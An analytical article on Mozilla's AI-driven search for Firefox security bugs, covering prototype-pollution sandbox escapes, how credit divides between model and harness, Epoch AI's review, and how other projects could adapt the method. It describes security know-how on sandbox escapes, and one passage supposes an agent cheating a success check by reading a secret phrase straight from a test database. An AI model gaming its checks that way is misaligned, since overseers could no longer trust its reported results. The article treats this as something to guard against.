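In JavaScript, an object can inherit properties from another object, called its prototype. If a script reads a property that an object doesn't have, the engine looks for it on the prototype. Many objects share the same prototype, so anyone who can change it can affect all of them.

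Suppose privileged code in the parent process creates an empty object to hold a website's permissions, then checks whether it has a property called `allowed`. The check should fail. But if an attacker has added `allowed` to the shared prototype, the check succeeds for every such object, even though the attacker never modified the objects themselves.

A real flaw of this sort appeared in 2022. *CVE-2022-1529 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, describes how an attacker could send the parent process a message that changed a prototype. This could eventually let the attacker's JavaScript run in the parent with its full privileges.

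Mozilla froze the prototypes so that code could no longer modify them, rather than continuing to fix each place where a message might change one. The May post doesn't give a bug number for the change, but it is probably the one in Mozilla's *Try to automatically seal Object/Array/Function constructors/prototypes in the shared system global*, a Bugzilla entry from 2022. The developers proposed it as a follow-up to Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack widely used software. They had fixed the original flaw separately and wanted a structural defence against similar ones.

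The change was harder than Mozilla's developers expected because some legitimate code also modified prototypes. A library used by Firefox's developer tools and another used in automated tests each tried to replace a standard function. When the tests failed, Mozilla withdrew the first version, then limited the protection to an environment shared by Firefox's own privileged scripts, leaving out the browser's windows. This version shipped in Firefox 102, and Mozilla also added it to the extended-support release of the time.

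Four years later, the logs gave Mozilla unusually direct evidence that the defence worked. Engineers could see agents try a known method of attack and fail because of a specific protection, whereas an agent's failure usually proves little. Mozilla called this more rewarding than finding and fixing more bugs. The logs cover only this one route out of the sandbox, and Mozilla hasn't published them or the number of attempts.

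## How much depended on the model, and what can other projects reuse?

When Mozilla announced the 271 bugs in April, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, emphasised the model. "Computers were completely incapable of doing this a few months ago," he wrote, in a passage that TechSpot quoted. By June, Brian Grinstead was giving about half the credit to the harness, the software around the model. The show notes in Lenny's Newsletter put the split at "close to 50-50", and Vo also describes shared credit. Both summarise the same interview, so the figure is one engineer's rough judgement, and his own team built the harness.

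### Why the credit is hard to divide

Mozilla found that a better model improves every stage of the search, from spotting bugs to explaining them. These gains multiply, so small improvements at each stage can produce a large one overall.

Suppose the files under search contain 1,000 undiscovered bugs. A model that suspects 40 percent of them and can trigger 30 percent of those will confirm 120. A better model that suspects 60 percent and can trigger 60 percent of those will confirm 360, three times as many, although neither rate more than doubled. Better explanations help engineers fix bugs faster, though they don't add to the number confirmed. Faster fixes matter here because the 271 are bugs that Mozilla had fixed in time for one release.

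The harness also multiplies the total. An agent that can't run Firefox can't confirm anything by Mozilla's standard, however good the model is, and even the best harness would confirm nothing with a weak enough model. The total therefore can't really be divided into a share for each.

### The comparison of 22 and 271

Mozilla's April announcement reported that Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 bugs and, in the next paragraph, that Mythos Preview had identified 271. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) reproduces both paragraphs. Anthropic's researchers ran the Opus 4.6 search, and Firefox 148 contained most of the fixes. TechSpot instead wrote that Mozilla had pointed Opus 4.6 at Firefox 148 and that it flagged "just 22" bugs, presenting the figures as a contest between models.

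The ratio is about 12 to 1, but it compares 271 bugs for Mythos Preview with 22 CVEs for Opus 4.6. Outside reports normally get one CVE each, so 22 CVEs is close to 22 bugs, and converting the units wouldn't change the ratio much. Counting CVEs for both models would put Opus 4.6 ahead, 22 to 3, because Mozilla grouped its own staff's findings for Firefox 150 into only three CVEs.

The searches themselves differed much more:

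- Anthropic searched for two weeks. Mozilla hasn't said how long Mythos Preview ran or how much computing it used.
- Anthropic's team began with the JavaScript engine and worked through C++ files. Mozilla ranked its targets and also let agents alter the content process to look for sandbox escapes.
- Mozilla's engineers had spent weeks improving their harness with Opus 4.6 before they tried the new model.
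- Mozilla had already fixed most of what Opus 4.6 found. This counts in Mythos Preview's favour, because it had to find bugs that the earlier searches had missed.

The number of bugs that Opus 4.6 found in Mozilla's own harness would make a much better comparison, but Mozilla has only called that number "impressive". Other models were useful in the harness, since they account for roughly 37 of April's fixes. Later discoveries did not depend on Mythos Preview either, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber also found bugs in Firefox.

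Even if the twelvefold increase were a fair measure, it would be consistent with both Grinstead's estimate and Holley's enthusiasm. If the model and the harness contributed equally, each multiplied the total by about 3.5. A model twelve times better in an unchanged harness would produce the same increase.

### The critics and Epoch AI's review

Some of the doubts concerned Anthropic's publicity more than Mozilla's results. On LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, the commenter aphedges recommended "The Boy That Cried Mythos", a post on Davi Ottenheimer's blog, flyingpenguin. The post compares Anthropic's marketing with its research report. In *another positive from the blog*, aphedges (2026) concluded that the report made much weaker claims than the marketing.

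aphedges then objected that Mozilla's two figures reflected poor experimental design, and that the models should search the same code under the same conditions, with the results tested for statistical significance. In a reply also titled *another positive from the blog* (2026), malmedal answered that Firefox's developers were improving their software, not writing an academic paper, and that their experience was still useful to people deciding whether to use Mythos.

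I think that is right as far as it goes.

The 271 fixed bugs are reason enough for a manager to try the model. But a project with a limited budget may have to choose between paying for a better model and spending time on its harness, so it needs the comparison aphedges wanted.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence published in June 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them. The improvement in exploitation is clear. Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months.

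Epoch AI had no flaw-finding benchmark that could still separate the best models, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations. The count exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But spending had also risen. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used its models to secure important software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

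The curl project offers a rough comparison with Firefox, because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, along with four false positives. False positives had kept Mozilla's AI trials on Firefox small before 2026, so Mythos Preview may have found many bugs in Firefox partly because earlier models had left so many unfound. But curl is only one project, and it has been heavily audited.

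Mozilla's task falls between Epoch AI's two categories. Its agents have to find an unknown bug and then make the browser crash, and Epoch AI counts working out how to cause a crash as part of exploitation. Opus 4.6 was already fairly good at causing crashes, scoring 74 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Epoch AI puts the practical ceiling there at 95 percent, so a model that reached it would trigger less than a third more of those bugs than Opus 4.6 did. Firefox's bugs may be harder, but the gap between models would have to be far bigger for better test cases alone to explain a twelvefold increase.

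It is also not certain which version of Mythos Preview Mozilla tested. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in these abilities, from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. Mozilla's announcement mentions "an early version". If Mozilla tested the weaker one, the harness probably accounts for more of its results.

### A comparison that would settle it

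A fair test would start with one copy of Firefox that contains no fixes for either model's findings. An old release would be risky, because a model's training data might describe bugs Mozilla has since fixed. The testers would choose files at random and give both models the same harness, prompts and budget for each file. Engineers who didn't know which model had produced a report would decide whether it described a real security bug.

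Suppose the test covers 100 files. Mythos Preview finds bugs in 30, Opus 4.6 finds bugs in 12, and 10 files are on both lists. That leaves 20 files where only Mythos Preview succeeds and two where only Opus 4.6 does. If the models were equally good, each of these 22 files would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 2 would occur by chance about once in 8,000 tests.

The testers could then give Opus 4.6 more time on the 20 files where it missed bugs. If it eventually found the same bugs, Mythos Preview's advantage would be mostly speed.

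To measure the harness as well, they would have to repeat everything with a simpler one. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers of confirmed bugs:

| | Simple harness | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 | 20 |
| Mythos Preview | 15 | 60 |

In this example the better model triples the total and the better harness quadruples it. Somebody who saw only the 5 and the 60 might credit the whole twelvefold increase to the model. Similarly, the public figures of 22 and 271 don't show how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the harness.

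### What another project can copy

Mozilla advises other projects to start now with a very simple prompt and whatever model is available, then watch what the agent does and improve the setup. According to Lenny's Newsletter, a basic version needs only one prompt and a command-line coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Starting early also helped Mozilla be ready when a better model arrived.

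How much of Mozilla's harness a project can reuse depends on the software. The developers of a small C library that reads image files, for example, could copy the search loop almost unchanged. The agent would write damaged images instead of web pages, and AddressSanitizer would detect memory errors. The developers would have little need to rank files and no content process to alter. But they would still need their own way to recognise duplicates, judge severity and release fixes, which is why Mozilla considers the pipeline specific to each project.

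An online invoicing service written in a memory-safe language is a harder case. Its worst flaw might let one customer read another's invoices without causing a crash, so the developers would have to create another signal that an attack had worked. They could put a secret phrase in customer B's invoice, log the agent in as customer A, and count a success only if the agent returned the phrase. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's review, also uses a secret string to check whether an attack worked.

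This signal would miss a flaw that let customer A change the invoice without reading it, and an agent might cheat by taking the phrase straight from the test database. The developers would need more checks for other flaws and a verifier to catch the cheating. Vo notes that most teams have neither a signal as clear as AddressSanitizer's nor infrastructure on Firefox's scale.

Vo also suggests using the method for website design and for cleaning up old code. Grinstead mentioned performance work, which seems a better fit because a timer can show whether a change made the program faster. If only another model evaluates a design, the agent can succeed by producing something that model happens to rate highly.

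### Mozilla's published tools

By 21 June, when Vo's article appeared, Mozilla had released some of its tools as an open-source package called fx-audit-mcp. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. The package's PyPI page explains how to use it with Claude Code and with pydantic-ai, a general kit for building agents, so the tools don't depend on Mozilla's harness. Programmers can also call the testing and building tools directly from Python.

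Most of the package works only with Firefox and its components, though a setting lets the four Bugzilla tools connect to another organisation's Bugzilla. The package is most useful to outside researchers, who now need a reproducible test case to earn a bounty from Mozilla.

Other projects can learn more from the design of the browser test, which takes a web page and reports whether it crashed Firefox. The image library's developers could write a similar tool for damaged images, and the agent could use it without knowing how it works. None of the package's ten tools ranks files or checks for cheating, so the developers would have to build those parts themselves.

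### The cost of copying it

Mozilla had help that other projects may not get. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it free use of their advanced models, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from late November. Security fixes take up 27 percent of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, according to the same report. A project with a few volunteers can't reassign people on that scale, and other projects, including curl, have struggled to keep up with the flaws that AI finds.

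Mozilla director Sylvestre Ledru was cautious in *Firefox & security LLM* (2026), a summer talk at the security conference Pass the SALT. According to the abstract, models can speed up some security work, but developers must ground them, review their output and fit them carefully into existing practices.

### Scanning patches as they arrive

The spring search mostly covered old code. In May, Mozilla planned to add the analysis "in the near future" to its continuous integration system, which automatically builds and tests changes to Firefox. An agent would then examine each new patch as it landed. Techzine reported that Mozilla was still investigating how to do this.

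Mozilla expected searching patches to work at least as well as searching whole files. A patch gives the agent a much smaller target, and the developer who wrote it still remembers what it was meant to do. If the agent finds a bug quickly enough, Mozilla can fix it before it reaches the ordinary release and doesn't have to adapt the fix for older versions.

The agent would still have to read code outside the patch. A developer might change a function so that it sometimes releases an object early, which is harmless until code in another file uses the object again. Mozilla would also have to decide how much computing to spend on each patch, since most patches contain no security bug. Grinstead told Vo that a ranking like the one for files could help with scanning commits, the individual changes developers save to the code.

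It's unclear whether Mozilla had begun scanning patches by late 2026. In their November newsletter, Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote that Mozilla was still using leading models to find and fix security bugs, but they didn't mention patch scanning.
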